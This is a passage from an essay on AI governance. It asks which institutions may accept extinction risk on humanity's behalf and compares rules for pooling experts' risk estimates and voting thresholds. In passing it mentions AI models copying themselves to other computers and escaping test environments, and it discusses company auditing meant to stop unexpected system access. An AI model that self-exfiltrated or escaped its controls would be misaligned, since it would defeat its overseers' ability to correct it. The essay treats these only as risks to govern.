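An elected government has a better claim to this authority than a company's board. Its citizens can criticise and remove it, and those who lose one vote may win the next. This gives citizens, but not foreigners, a reason to obey laws they dislike. The winner of the 2024 American presidential election received about 77 million votes, less than 1% of humanity. A decision by the American government to accept a risk to everyone might be democratic for Americans, but it would be as unilateral for the rest of the world as a company's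 decision.

French voters could accept the risks of nuclear testing for France, but they had no authority to accept them for Australia. In the 1960s and 1970s, France exploded nuclear bombs in the air over its Pacific territories, and fallout reached other countries. Australia and New Zealand complained to the International Court of Justice, which told France in June 1973 to avoid depositing fallout on them while it considered the case. France kept testing that summer and the next, then announced that it would move its tests underground. The court held that this promise was legally binding. Australia could at least measure the fallout, but a dangerous training run may leave nothing to measure until it is too late.

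American rules for frontier AI are still largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. According to Basu, President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", and it asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

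The Accord set no dates, so the White House and the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| end of December 2026 | set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| end of December 2026 | engage an auditor from outside the company |
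| end of December 2026 | publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| end of January 2027 | bring its own minimum standards for those controls into force |
| end of January 2027 | try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They are a sensible response to the year's incidents, but the pledges remain voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' findings. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that the Accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or punish a company. None of the five commitments limits the risk of catastrophe that a company may impose, so each company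 still decides how much to impose.

The American government also has reasons to favour speed. Austin recounts Trump's warning that companies that slowed AI development would face the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of the companies that signed the Accord, said the country had to win the race "absolutely". A government that wants to beat China may underestimate the danger for the same reasons as a company that wants to beat its competitors.

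Secrecy makes this harder to correct. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier systems. Even American voters can't judge whether the officials' standards are good if they aren't allowed to read them.

### Amodei's outline for a law

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress make much of this compulsory for companies at or near the frontier. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the details. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. A company would also have to wait before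 using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the law would stop models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz quotes and supports these passages.

The outline would give public officials the power to refuse, which is a great improvement on letting each company judge itself. Someone would still have to decide how much safety is enough for a given increase in capability. If only the companies understand that question, officials may adopt the companies' answer.

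Karpf had already objected in September that Amodei shouldn't be the one to set the pace. He believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, and that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside a company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employee at the next desk will eventually apply for that employee's job, and that the result will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

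The November outline answers part of this criticism, because its evaluators would have legal backing. They would still be tempted to join the companies, though Congress could pay them properly and bar them from doing so for a few years. A proposal isn't wrong just because its author would gain from it. An elected legislature can examine it, hear from his rivals and critics, and change it.

Anthropic's own behaviour is good evidence that its leaders shouldn't set the pace alone. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. If the head of a company thinks a longer wait is right but can't or won't impose it,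 someone else needs the power to do so.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Polls suggest that Americans want more caution than they are getting. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

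The wording matters a great deal. The Quinnipiac question is more informative than one about safety alone because it mentions a drawback, slower development. But that drawback is minor to someone who doesn't expect much from AI. A patient waiting for a cure might answer differently if the question mentioned cures.

The Wall Street Journal's figures are harder to interpret because more people favoured a pause than favoured immediate regulation, although a pause would almost certainly require regulation. This may be because the question combined AI with data centres, so someone who disliked the noise or the electricity bills could support a pause without worrying about extinction.

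These polls are good evidence that the American public hasn't endorsed a race. They don't measure what risk of extinction people would accept, because none of the three questions was about that. They also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

### A group of leading states

The United States and China could decide together. They have nearly all the frontier developers, and they could enforce a decision by controlling chips and data centres. Working together would also remove the main excuse each gives for racing. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, point out that American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by saying that China would win.

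Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think the two countries are in a stag hunt, which is another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Each country needs assurance that the other will slow down too. If the companies engage the evaluators and set the thresholds, the evaluators can't give a rival government that assurance. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a first step.

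Two governments that trusted each other could still treat everyone else badly. They might agree on a risk that suited both of them, or stop other countries from developing AI while they continued. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a similar flaw. It recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. The five promised to negotiate disarmament but still have their weapons. India refused to join such an unequal treaty, but nearly every other country joined, partly because the treaty offered them peaceful nuclear technology and some protection from nuclear-armed neighbours.

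An agreement on AI could win support in the same way, by sharing medicines and other benefits. That would make it more acceptable, but other countries would also need to help decide whether to go ahead, because otherwise they would be compensated for a risk that somebody else had chosen.

### Treaties and the United Nations

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The draft relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

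Countries that sign a treaty only prohibiting superintelligence don't accept the risk of building it on anyone's behalf, so they need less authority than they would to permit it. People who hoped for cures would still lose out. But the draft is meant to prevent the *premature* creation of superintelligence, so its members would someday have to decide to allow it. They would then be accepting a risk for everyone, including people in countries that never joined. A treaty should therefore settle in advance who makes that decision, since the most powerful members will probably claim the right if it doesn't.

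The United Nations comes closest to representing everybody, but it represents people unevenly. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. A General Assembly resolution about AI would also be only a recommendation. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the countries with the most to lose from a limit on AI could block it.

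The UN's new AI bodies don't have the power to decide whether to accept the risk. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange views. The panel could help with one of the worst problems, which is that most governments depend on AI companies' own estimates of the risk. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to connect the Dialogue to deliberation by ordinary people.

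American opposition limits how far these bodies can develop. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announces "the rejection of global governance". Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Trump said in China the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

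These precedents are encouraging but uneven. Under Üzümcü, inspectors oversaw the destruction of the chemical weapons that Syria had declared, but it had not declared them all. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The World Health Organization can declare an emergency but can't force a country to admit investigators. An international body therefore needs both strong formal powers and governments willing to use them against a powerful member.

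### A citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A lottery that picked 1,000 people from the whole world would select roughly 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. No existing institution represents humanity so accurately. Landemore and Tang want a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments, and they think it could help to slow AI development.

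Citizens' assemblies offer some experience to build on. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, with climate change as its first subject. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters did so by referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The Irish assembly worked better partly because the whole electorate had the final vote.

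A full global process might take years, so Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a three-stage process with a quicker start. First, AI systems would ask a large share of humanity what AI should do and what it should never do, and draft a statement within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which the UN could convene and which could change or replace the earlier results.

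The first stage would use the companies' own chatbots, because some of them reach around a billion people. Landemore admits that this would have limited legitimacy. People who don't use chatbots would be left out, and she reports an investigation by The Economist in which 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries compared. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. That is a fair defence of a first draft of principles, but a poor one of a decision to accept a risk of extinction, because nobody could correct that decision if it led to extinction.

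Using the chatbots would also let the companies influence the verdict on themselves, because they would control the systems that ask the questions and summarise the answers. An independent assembly could also be influenced to some extent, since whoever chooses the expert witnesses can steer the discussion. If the organisers invited only the developer who estimates the risk at 1%, the members would probably reach a different conclusion than if they also heard from the one who estimates it at 25%. An authoritarian government might also pressure members from its own country.

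Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen at random, so they won't necessarily be experts. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it should bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. In an emergency, officials would have to act quickly within limits that an assembly had set beforehand, and an assembly could judge afterwards whether they had kept to them.

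Dividing the work among several institutions seems better than looking for one that passes every test. A global assembly could recommend the highest acceptable risk, a scientific body could estimate the actual risk, and states could enforce the limit. The assembly's recommendation would still bind nobody until governments adopted it. Landemore expects her global constitution for AI to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. The Declaration has had decades to gain influence, and a constitution for AI may not have that long.

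### The danger of a world authority

An institution strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might become a danger itself. It would need to inspect data centres everywhere and overrule powerful governments. If a dictator or a small group captured it, they could use the same powers to suppress opposition, and nobody outside would be strong enough to resist. The result could be a permanent world dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe.

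Suppose that competition between developers carries a 12% risk of catastrophe, and that an effective authority would lower the risk from AI to 4%. Creating the authority reduces the total risk only if the chance of it becoming a permanent tyranny is below about 8%. People will disagree about that chance as much as they disagree about AI. If a country imposed such an authority by force because it was confident the authority would be benign, it would be making another unilateral decision on everyone's behalf.

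Governments have rejected a world authority over a dangerous technology before. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body that would control all dangerous atomic work, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, in part because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. A country behind in AI would be similarly suspicious of a plan that let the leader disarm last.

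Landemore and Tang reply that pacing AI doesn't require placing it under "a single world power". If the countries are in a stag hunt, reliable information may be enough to keep them cooperating, and inspectors who can only report are much less dangerous than a world police force. Governments could also divide the powers so that data centre inspectors can't order sanctions, and have the powers expire unless most members renew them.

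Without an international authority, one company or country might win the race to build superintelligence and use it to control everyone else. It would then be a world authority without treaty limits or other countries' consent. People who fear concentrated power therefore have reason to worry about an open race as well as a treaty.

However, the safeguards will become harder to maintain. Today an authority could concentrate on a small number of very large data centres. If better methods eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary computers, the authority would have to watch far more people, and its narrow inspections could gradually turn into the kind of surveillance its critics fear. An authority with limited powers is therefore better suited to delaying superintelligence for some years than to preventing it forever.

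## Ways to turn conflicting estimates into one decision

Anyone with the authority to decide about advanced AI will still hear conflicting estimates of the danger. A treaty council that asked the five imaginary developers how much risk AI adds would hear 1%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 25%, and it would need a rule for turning those estimates into a yes or a no.

The council could combine the five estimates into a pooled estimate, a single probability calculated by a stated rule, and permit building if it is below the limit. The mean of the five estimates is 10%, and the median is 8%. Statisticians also average log-odds, which means converting each probability to odds (4% is 4 to 96), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability, here 6.5%. This method measures differences between estimates as ratios, so moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from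 10% to 20%.

Alternatively, each developer could compare its own estimate with the limit and vote. The council would then have to decide how many votes are enough.

### The same estimates under different rules

If the other dangers come to 5% and AI would remove half of them, building AI lowers the total risk only if AI adds less than about 2.6%. At that limit, only the rule that lets any developer act alone permits building. If the other dangers come to 15% instead, the limit rises to 0.075 divided by 0.925, or about 8.1%, and the rules disagree.

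| Rule | Figure the limit must exceed | Limit of 2.6% | Limit of 8.1% | Other danger needed, if AI removes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may act | 1% | build | build | 2% |
| Average of log-odds | 6.5% | don't build | build | 12.3% |
| Median, or a majority vote | 8% | don't build | build | 14.8% |
| Mean | 10% | don't build | don't build | 18.2% |
| Four-fifths vote | 12% | don't build | don't build | 21.4% |
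| Unanimous vote | 25% | don't build | don't build | 40% |

At the higher limit, building would raise the total risk from 15% to about 16.8% according to the mean, but lower it to 14.9% according to the median and 13.5% according to the average of log-odds. The council could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on which method it used, even though nobody had changed their mind.

The choice of rule is therefore partly a moral one. The median ignores how alarmed the most worried developer is. If the developer at 25% had said 90%, the median would still be 8%, but the mean would rise to 23%. People who think a strong warning should count even when few give it have a reason to prefer the mean, while those who fear that one alarmist could deny everyone a cure have a reason to prefer the median. Requiring unanimity protects people from a mistaken launch but leaves them exposed to a mistaken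 refusal. Researchers could use better data on forecasters to find the most accurate rule, but not to determine how much worse one of these mistakes is than the other.

### What each average assumes

The mean is the right pooled estimate if exactly one of the five estimates is correct and each is equally likely to be correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with a simpler case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you don't know which to trust. The essay recommends the mean, 5.5%, over the figure of about 3.2% that comes from averaging log odds.

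Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each estimate draws on different evidence, because an extreme estimate may then come from someone who has learned something important. It also beat both the mean and the median when Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods in 2014 on 69 ordinary questions about world politics.

However, one overconfident person can greatly distort an average of log-odds. If the developer at 1% lowered its estimate to 0.001%, the mean would fall only to 9.8%, but the average of log-odds would fall to 1.7%, low enough to permit building even under the 2.6% limit. If anyone reported zero, the average of log-odds would give zero whatever the others thought.

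The mean can also change depending on whether the group averages its estimates before or after taking new evidence into account. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) argue in *Groupthink* that a group whose members share the same values should revise its pooled probability by Bayes' rule, as a rational individual would. Suppose a safety test produces a result that is 4.4 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If the five developers average their estimates and then allow for the test, they get 2.46%, which is just under the limit (2.56% before rounding), so they would build. If each of them allows for the test before they average, they get 2.63% and would not build. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.6% in either order.

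Averaging estimates can't replace sharing the evidence behind them. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and both people draw one. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the chance of an even number at 10%. Any average of their estimates is also 10%, but they drew two white balls, so the true answer is 100%. Two AI evaluators could make the same mistake if one found that a model could copy itself to other computers, the other found that it would try to, and each assumed that what the other had found was unlikely.

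### Votes and shared errors

Voting works very well against independent errors. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, if any one of five parties can undertake an initiative worth −1, somebody does so 58% of the time. A majority vote lowers this to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues explain that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, so one extremely optimistic estimate has no influence on it. They add that voting reduces bias only if the parties' biases are at least partly independent.

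Suppose again that all five parties overestimate the initiative's value by 0.5.

| Votes needed | Harmful initiative approved | The same, with a shared bias of 0.5 | Good initiative approved, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 58% | 84% | 99.99% |
| Three of five | 3% | 17% | 97% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 3% | 82% |
| All five | 0.01% | 0.3% | 42% |

A majority vote still helps a great deal, but it now fails about one time in six. Adding voters lowers the failure rate as long as each is more likely than not to vote correctly. With 25 voters and the same bias, a majority would approve the harmful initiative only about 2% of the time. But if the shared bias is 1.5, each voter is wrong 69% of the time, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of five is then wrong 83% of the time.

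Shared errors that are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic also limit how much voting can help. If the parties' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that a majority approves the harmful initiative never falls below about 8%, however many vote. A council would gain more from one evaluator who used different methods than from twenty who read the same test results.

How many votes to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose good and harmful initiatives are equally common and the voters' errors are independent. Requiring four votes out of five is better than requiring three if approving a harmful initiative is more than about 5.3 times as bad as rejecting a good one. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if it is more than about 150 times as bad. Extinction could easily be that much worse than a delay, but requiring all five votes would also mean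 rejecting most good initiatives.

### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, works out such a threshold for geoengineering. Weitzman, a climate economist, worried that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is so cheap, at roughly $8 billion a year, that a country with a medium-sized economy could cool the whole planet by itself. The country that wanted the most cooling would get its way, and every other country would get more than it wanted. He called this a "free-driver" problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem that leads countries to cut their emissions too little.

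In Weitzman's model, each person has a preferred amount of cooling, and overshooting it harms them more than undershooting it by the same amount. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that overshooting is three times as bad. If 70 out of 100 people want a little more cooling, those 70 gain one unit each and the other 30 lose three units each, so the total loss of 90 exceeds the gain of 70. If 80 people want it, the gain of 80 exceeds the loss of 60. Gains and losses are equal when 75 people want it, so the best rule is to require three quarters of the votes for more cooling.

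In general, the share of votes required to increase the cooling equals the harm from overshooting divided by the combined harm from overshooting and undershooting. The required share is 3/4 if overshooting is three times as harmful as undershooting, and 4/5 if it is four times as harmful. By the same reasoning, a quarter of the votes should be enough to reduce the cooling in the three-to-one case. Weitzman proves that this pair of rules minimises the total harm, but only if everyone has the same ratio of harms and the harm grows in proportion to the distance from the level each prefers.

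The speed of AI development resembles the amount of cooling. Countries want different speeds, any leading developer can impose its own on everyone, and governments could adjust the speed up or down. Under Weitzman's rule, three quarters of the votes could speed development up and a quarter could slow it down. The rule fits the launch of a superintelligence less well, because a later vote couldn't reverse it, so a minority would need the power to stop the training run.

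The formula also gives awkward answers when one mistake is far worse than the other. If launching a dangerous AI is 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the required share is 99.9%, and eight million people could block a launch that everyone else wanted. This brings back the spoiler case, in which the most pessimistic people decide.

But Weitzman's voters disagree about what they want, whereas the five developers disagree about a fact. When people vote on a fact, each vote is evidence, and even a small majority can be very strong evidence. Suppose 101 people vote on an initiative that, before the vote, is as likely to be good as harmful, and each voter is as accurate as a single party in the model. If their errors are independent, a 53 to 48 vote in favor makes the odds about 4,200 to 1 that the initiative is good. Those odds would justify going ahead even if the harm were 1,000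 times as large as the benefit.

A margin of five votes would not be a reliable basis for a decision about human extinction, because the people voting would have read the same papers and their errors would not be independent. A high threshold for AI therefore mainly guards against shared error and protects people who would bear the danger but get little of the benefit. Neither purpose determines a precise threshold, such as three quarters.

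Weitzman thought countries should ideally settle the threshold before they know which side of the argument they will be on. It is late for that with AI, since the United States knows it is ahead and most countries know they have no frontier developer. Weitzman also admitted he had no good answer to why a country would agree to be bound by such a vote.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far the five developers have disagreed only about how great the danger is. When people disagree about both facts and values, even a unanimous vote can be misleading.

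*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values killing his opponent at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5. Each is 85% sure he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or +0.1, and prefers to fight. But they can't both be right about who is the better shot. If they averaged their beliefs, each would give himself an even chance of winning and expect −2.

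The same thing can happen when two developers vote on an AI project. One wants humans to remain in charge and is 85% sure that they will. The other wants machines to replace us and is 85% sure that this will happen. If their utilities match the duellists', both vote to build. Their votes then agree completely, even though at least one of them is badly mistaken about what they are building.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that a shared preference has no authority over society when the reasons behind it contradict one another. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, and the others because they expect it to change almost nothing. Mongin concludes only that their agreement isn't a reason to build the bridge, not that nobody should build it.

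The duel also shows why it is hard to combine beliefs and values. If society adds up the two men's values, the total is −4 whoever wins, so it will reject the duel whatever probabilities it uses. Yet both men want to fight. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that such conflict is very general. They assumed that a group derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values, that it adopts any belief they all share, and that it never chooses one option when everyone prefers another. The only procedures that meet all these conditions are dictatorial, meaning the group takes all its beliefs from a single member.

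Mongin obtained a similar result from slightly different assumptions. If a group must be as consistent as a perfectly rational person and follow every unanimous preference, either one member's beliefs or values prevail or no procedure works. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), the difficulty remains even if the group's preferences can be much more flexible than a perfectly rational person's.

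These theorems show that a group has to give something up, not that fair collective decisions are impossible. Gilboa and colleagues think it is easy to choose what to give up. They would require society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the probabilities involved. Society's beliefs are then a weighted average of its members' beliefs, and its values are a weighted sum of its members' values. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) develops a rule of this sort that first puts everyone's values on a common scale, so that nobody gains influence by having stronger feelings.

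Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it learns something. He finds that the group must then add its members' values but combine their beliefs geometrically, which for a yes-or-no event means averaging log-odds. If the five developers count equally, the approach of Gilboa and colleagues gives 10% and Dietrich's gives 6.5%. With a limit of 8.1%, only Dietrich's approach permits building. Both are reasonable ideas of what makes a group rational, and few voters would have an opinion on which is better.

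*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lets society keep a range of probabilities rather than choose one. A range more accurately describes what five disagreeing developers know. But if the range runs from 1% to 25%, building would be acceptable at the low end and unacceptable at the high end, so the council would still need to decide how cautious to be.

### Pooling the parts or the whole

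Averaging each of the three numbers behind the net-risk claim separately can produce a conclusion that nobody holds.

Suppose two experts both think AI adds an 8% risk. One thinks the world is already very dangerous but AI can do little about it, and the other thinks the world is fairly safe and AI would remove the existing danger.

| | Other risk | Share AI removes | Total if nobody builds | Total if somebody builds |
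|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 40% | 10% | 40% | 41.1% |
| Second expert | 4% | 100% | 4% | 8% |
| Average of the two totals | | | 22% | 24.6% |
| Total from the averaged inputs | 22% | 55% | 22% | 17.1% |

Both experts conclude that building would make humanity less safe. Yet if the council averages their inputs, it will find that building lowers the total risk by nearly five points. Averaging combines the first expert's belief that the world is dangerous with the second expert's belief that the AI would be powerful, although neither expert believes both.

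The council should average the experts' totals instead. Both experts oppose building, though for different reasons, and building is a mistake whichever of them is right. A developer can make the same error without consulting anybody, by taking a high estimate of nuclear risk from one source and a high estimate of AI's usefulness from another.

### Honest reports and a single trial

A developer that knows the rule can report whatever figure produces the decision it wants. With the limit at 8.1%, the average of log-odds permits building, but the developer at 25% could prevent it by claiming 52%. The mean forbids building, but the three developers in favour could reverse this by all claiming zero, which would lower the mean to 7.4%. The other two would then exaggerate as well, and the council would learn very little about the developers' actual estimates.

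The median is much harder to manipulate. If the developer at 25% claims 99%, the median is still 8%. Weitzman notes that his rule has the same advantage. But the median can depend heavily on one developer's honesty. Here the developer at 8% is only a tenth of a percentage point below the limit, so everyone would try to influence that developer.

A company could also set up or finance friendly newcomers to win more votes, or vote and then ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider five nations, four of which agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. They suggest that the four have good reason to exclude it, because it would influence their decision without giving up its own freedom. This seems right for AI as well, although excluding a frontier developer from the vote doesn't stop it from building.

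On ordinary questions, one can encourage honesty by rewarding accuracy. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, people can count how many were rainy, and the forecaster is well calibrated if about ten were. But extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left afterwards to check the forecasts or pay the rewards, so a forecaster who wants the reward does best by saying that humanity will survive.

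Survival would also be weak evidence about who was right. Suppose we thought the developers who put the risk at 1% and 25% were equally likely to be correct. If humanity then survived, the odds would shift only to about 57 to 43 in favour of the optimist, but people would probably treat the optimist as vindicated. After several dangerous launches, the survivors might trust forecasters who had only been lucky.

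Forecasters can at least earn a reputation on related questions, such as when AI systems will be able to do a certain task or how often they will escape a test environment. Estimates from people who are usually wrong about these should get less weight. Another approach rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say, which can be scored without waiting for the event. This discourages wild exaggeration but also rewards people for sharing their colleagues' errors.

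### Experts for facts and the public for values

Suppose a panel of experts estimates the probabilities, and a global assembly like the one Landemore and Tang propose decides how much risk is acceptable. At the limit of 8.1%, the mean implies that building would raise the total risk by 1.75 percentage points. The assembly could accept that increase in return for cures and prosperity, or refuse any increase at all, without being mistaken about AI.

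This arrangement takes the group's beliefs from one set of answers and its values from another. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem therefore applies, and the arrangement will sometimes reject a project that everybody wants. Gilboa and colleagues would accept this when people agree because they hold contradictory beliefs, as with the duel. It will still be hard to explain to voters why a project they all supported was rejected.

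Facts and values are also hard to separate fully, because a seemingly technical choice, such as whether to use the mean or the average of log-odds, can decide the result. Experts who knew the five estimates could choose the method that gave the answer they preferred. The assembly should therefore choose the method, with advice, before the panel reports. It could also ask to see the result under several methods. At the limit of 2.6%, every method that combines the estimates rules out building, so the assembly could be confident in that answer without deciding which method is best. At 8.1%, it would learn that the evidence doesn't clearly favour either choice, and that waiting for better evidence might be more useful than refining the average.

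### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, proposed a two-part rule of this kind. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, and early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

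The Statement defines neither condition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any practical version "would not feel nice to sign", according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He was especially worried about waiting until superintelligence is proven safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue in the meantime. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

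Tegmark's reply is a good defence of a petition, but not of a rule that somebody has to apply. The details matter, and people who support the ban interpret it very differently. thezvi takes it to forbid any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, and thought in 2025 that this would hardly affect AI development for some years if superintelligence was as far away as sceptics believed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which describes what such a ban could look like, would prohibit all training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit some models already exceeded in 2025.

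A scientific consensus would have to be about a particular system and level of risk, because "safely" can't mean with no risk. thezvi, who signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a very low risk. A large panel, mostly of people with no stake in an AI company, could examine the evidence for a specific design. If nine tenths of them put the chance of catastrophe below an agreed figure, such as 0.5%, that would be a broad consensus. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were far from that, with a median estimate of 5%. The panel should also include people who use different methods, since a consensus among people with the same blind spot would meet the condition without making anyone safer.

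Public buy-in should mean more than a favourable poll. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites an American survey in which 64% supported holding back superintelligence and 5% supported the status quo. If those figures reversed next year after an advertising campaign by AI companies, that would hardly be strong buy-in by humanity. A better test would be large majorities in representative votes or assemblies, in countries that together contain most of the world's people, after participants had heard the panel's findings and its dissenters. The support should also outlast a change in public mood.

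Requiring both conditions protects people if the scientists are all wrong, or if the public would refuse a risk that the scientists consider small. But most people will base their view of the danger on what scientists tell them, so the public vote is a weak check on a scientific mistake. The vote is valuable mainly because it gives the people at risk a say.

The Statement also leaves out the comparison central to the net-risk claim. It would keep the ban until superintelligence is considered safe, even if going without it were more dangerous. Suppose other dangers carry a 30% chance of catastrophe, AI would halve that chance, and everyone agrees that AI would add a 5% risk of its own. Building it would lower the total risk from 30% to about 19%, but the ban would stay because no scientist could call a 5% chance of catastrophe safe. Supporters of the ban can reply that researchers might reduce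 the 5% to 1% while it lasts. This reply is convincing if the other dangers build up slowly, but much less so if they are likely to strike within a few years.

People sign the Statement for different reasons, some of which conflict. Its preamble mentions both the loss of freedom and the loss of control. A signatory who fears that a few companies will use superintelligence to rule everyone must think the companies could control it, while another may think that nobody could. This resembles spurious unanimity, but unlike in the duel, the two would still agree if they averaged their beliefs. They would both oppose building superintelligence because they consider both outcomes terrible.

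### Who has to win the vote

A high threshold favours whatever happens if it isn't met. Developers can now build unless governments stop them, but the Statement would bar them from building until scientists and the public agreed.

Suppose 64% of people want a ban, 36% don't, and any change requires three quarters of the votes. If there is no ban today, the 64% can't impose one and building continues. If there is already a ban, the 36% can't lift it. The same opinions lead to opposite results, depending only on whether a ban is already in place. AI companies therefore benefit when legislators insist on broad agreement before regulating, and their opponents would benefit from the same requirement once there was a ban.

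Weitzman's pair of rules avoids this. If it takes three quarters of the votes to permit building and only a quarter to stop it, then 36% is too few to permit it and 64% is more than enough to stop it, whatever the status quo. The rules still favour caution, but by a ratio that people have chosen openly and can argue about.

However, a cautious rule can last too long. Under Weitzman's rule, a determined quarter of the electorate could keep a ban in place for centuries, even after the danger had become very small. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those technologies couldn't have killed everyone.

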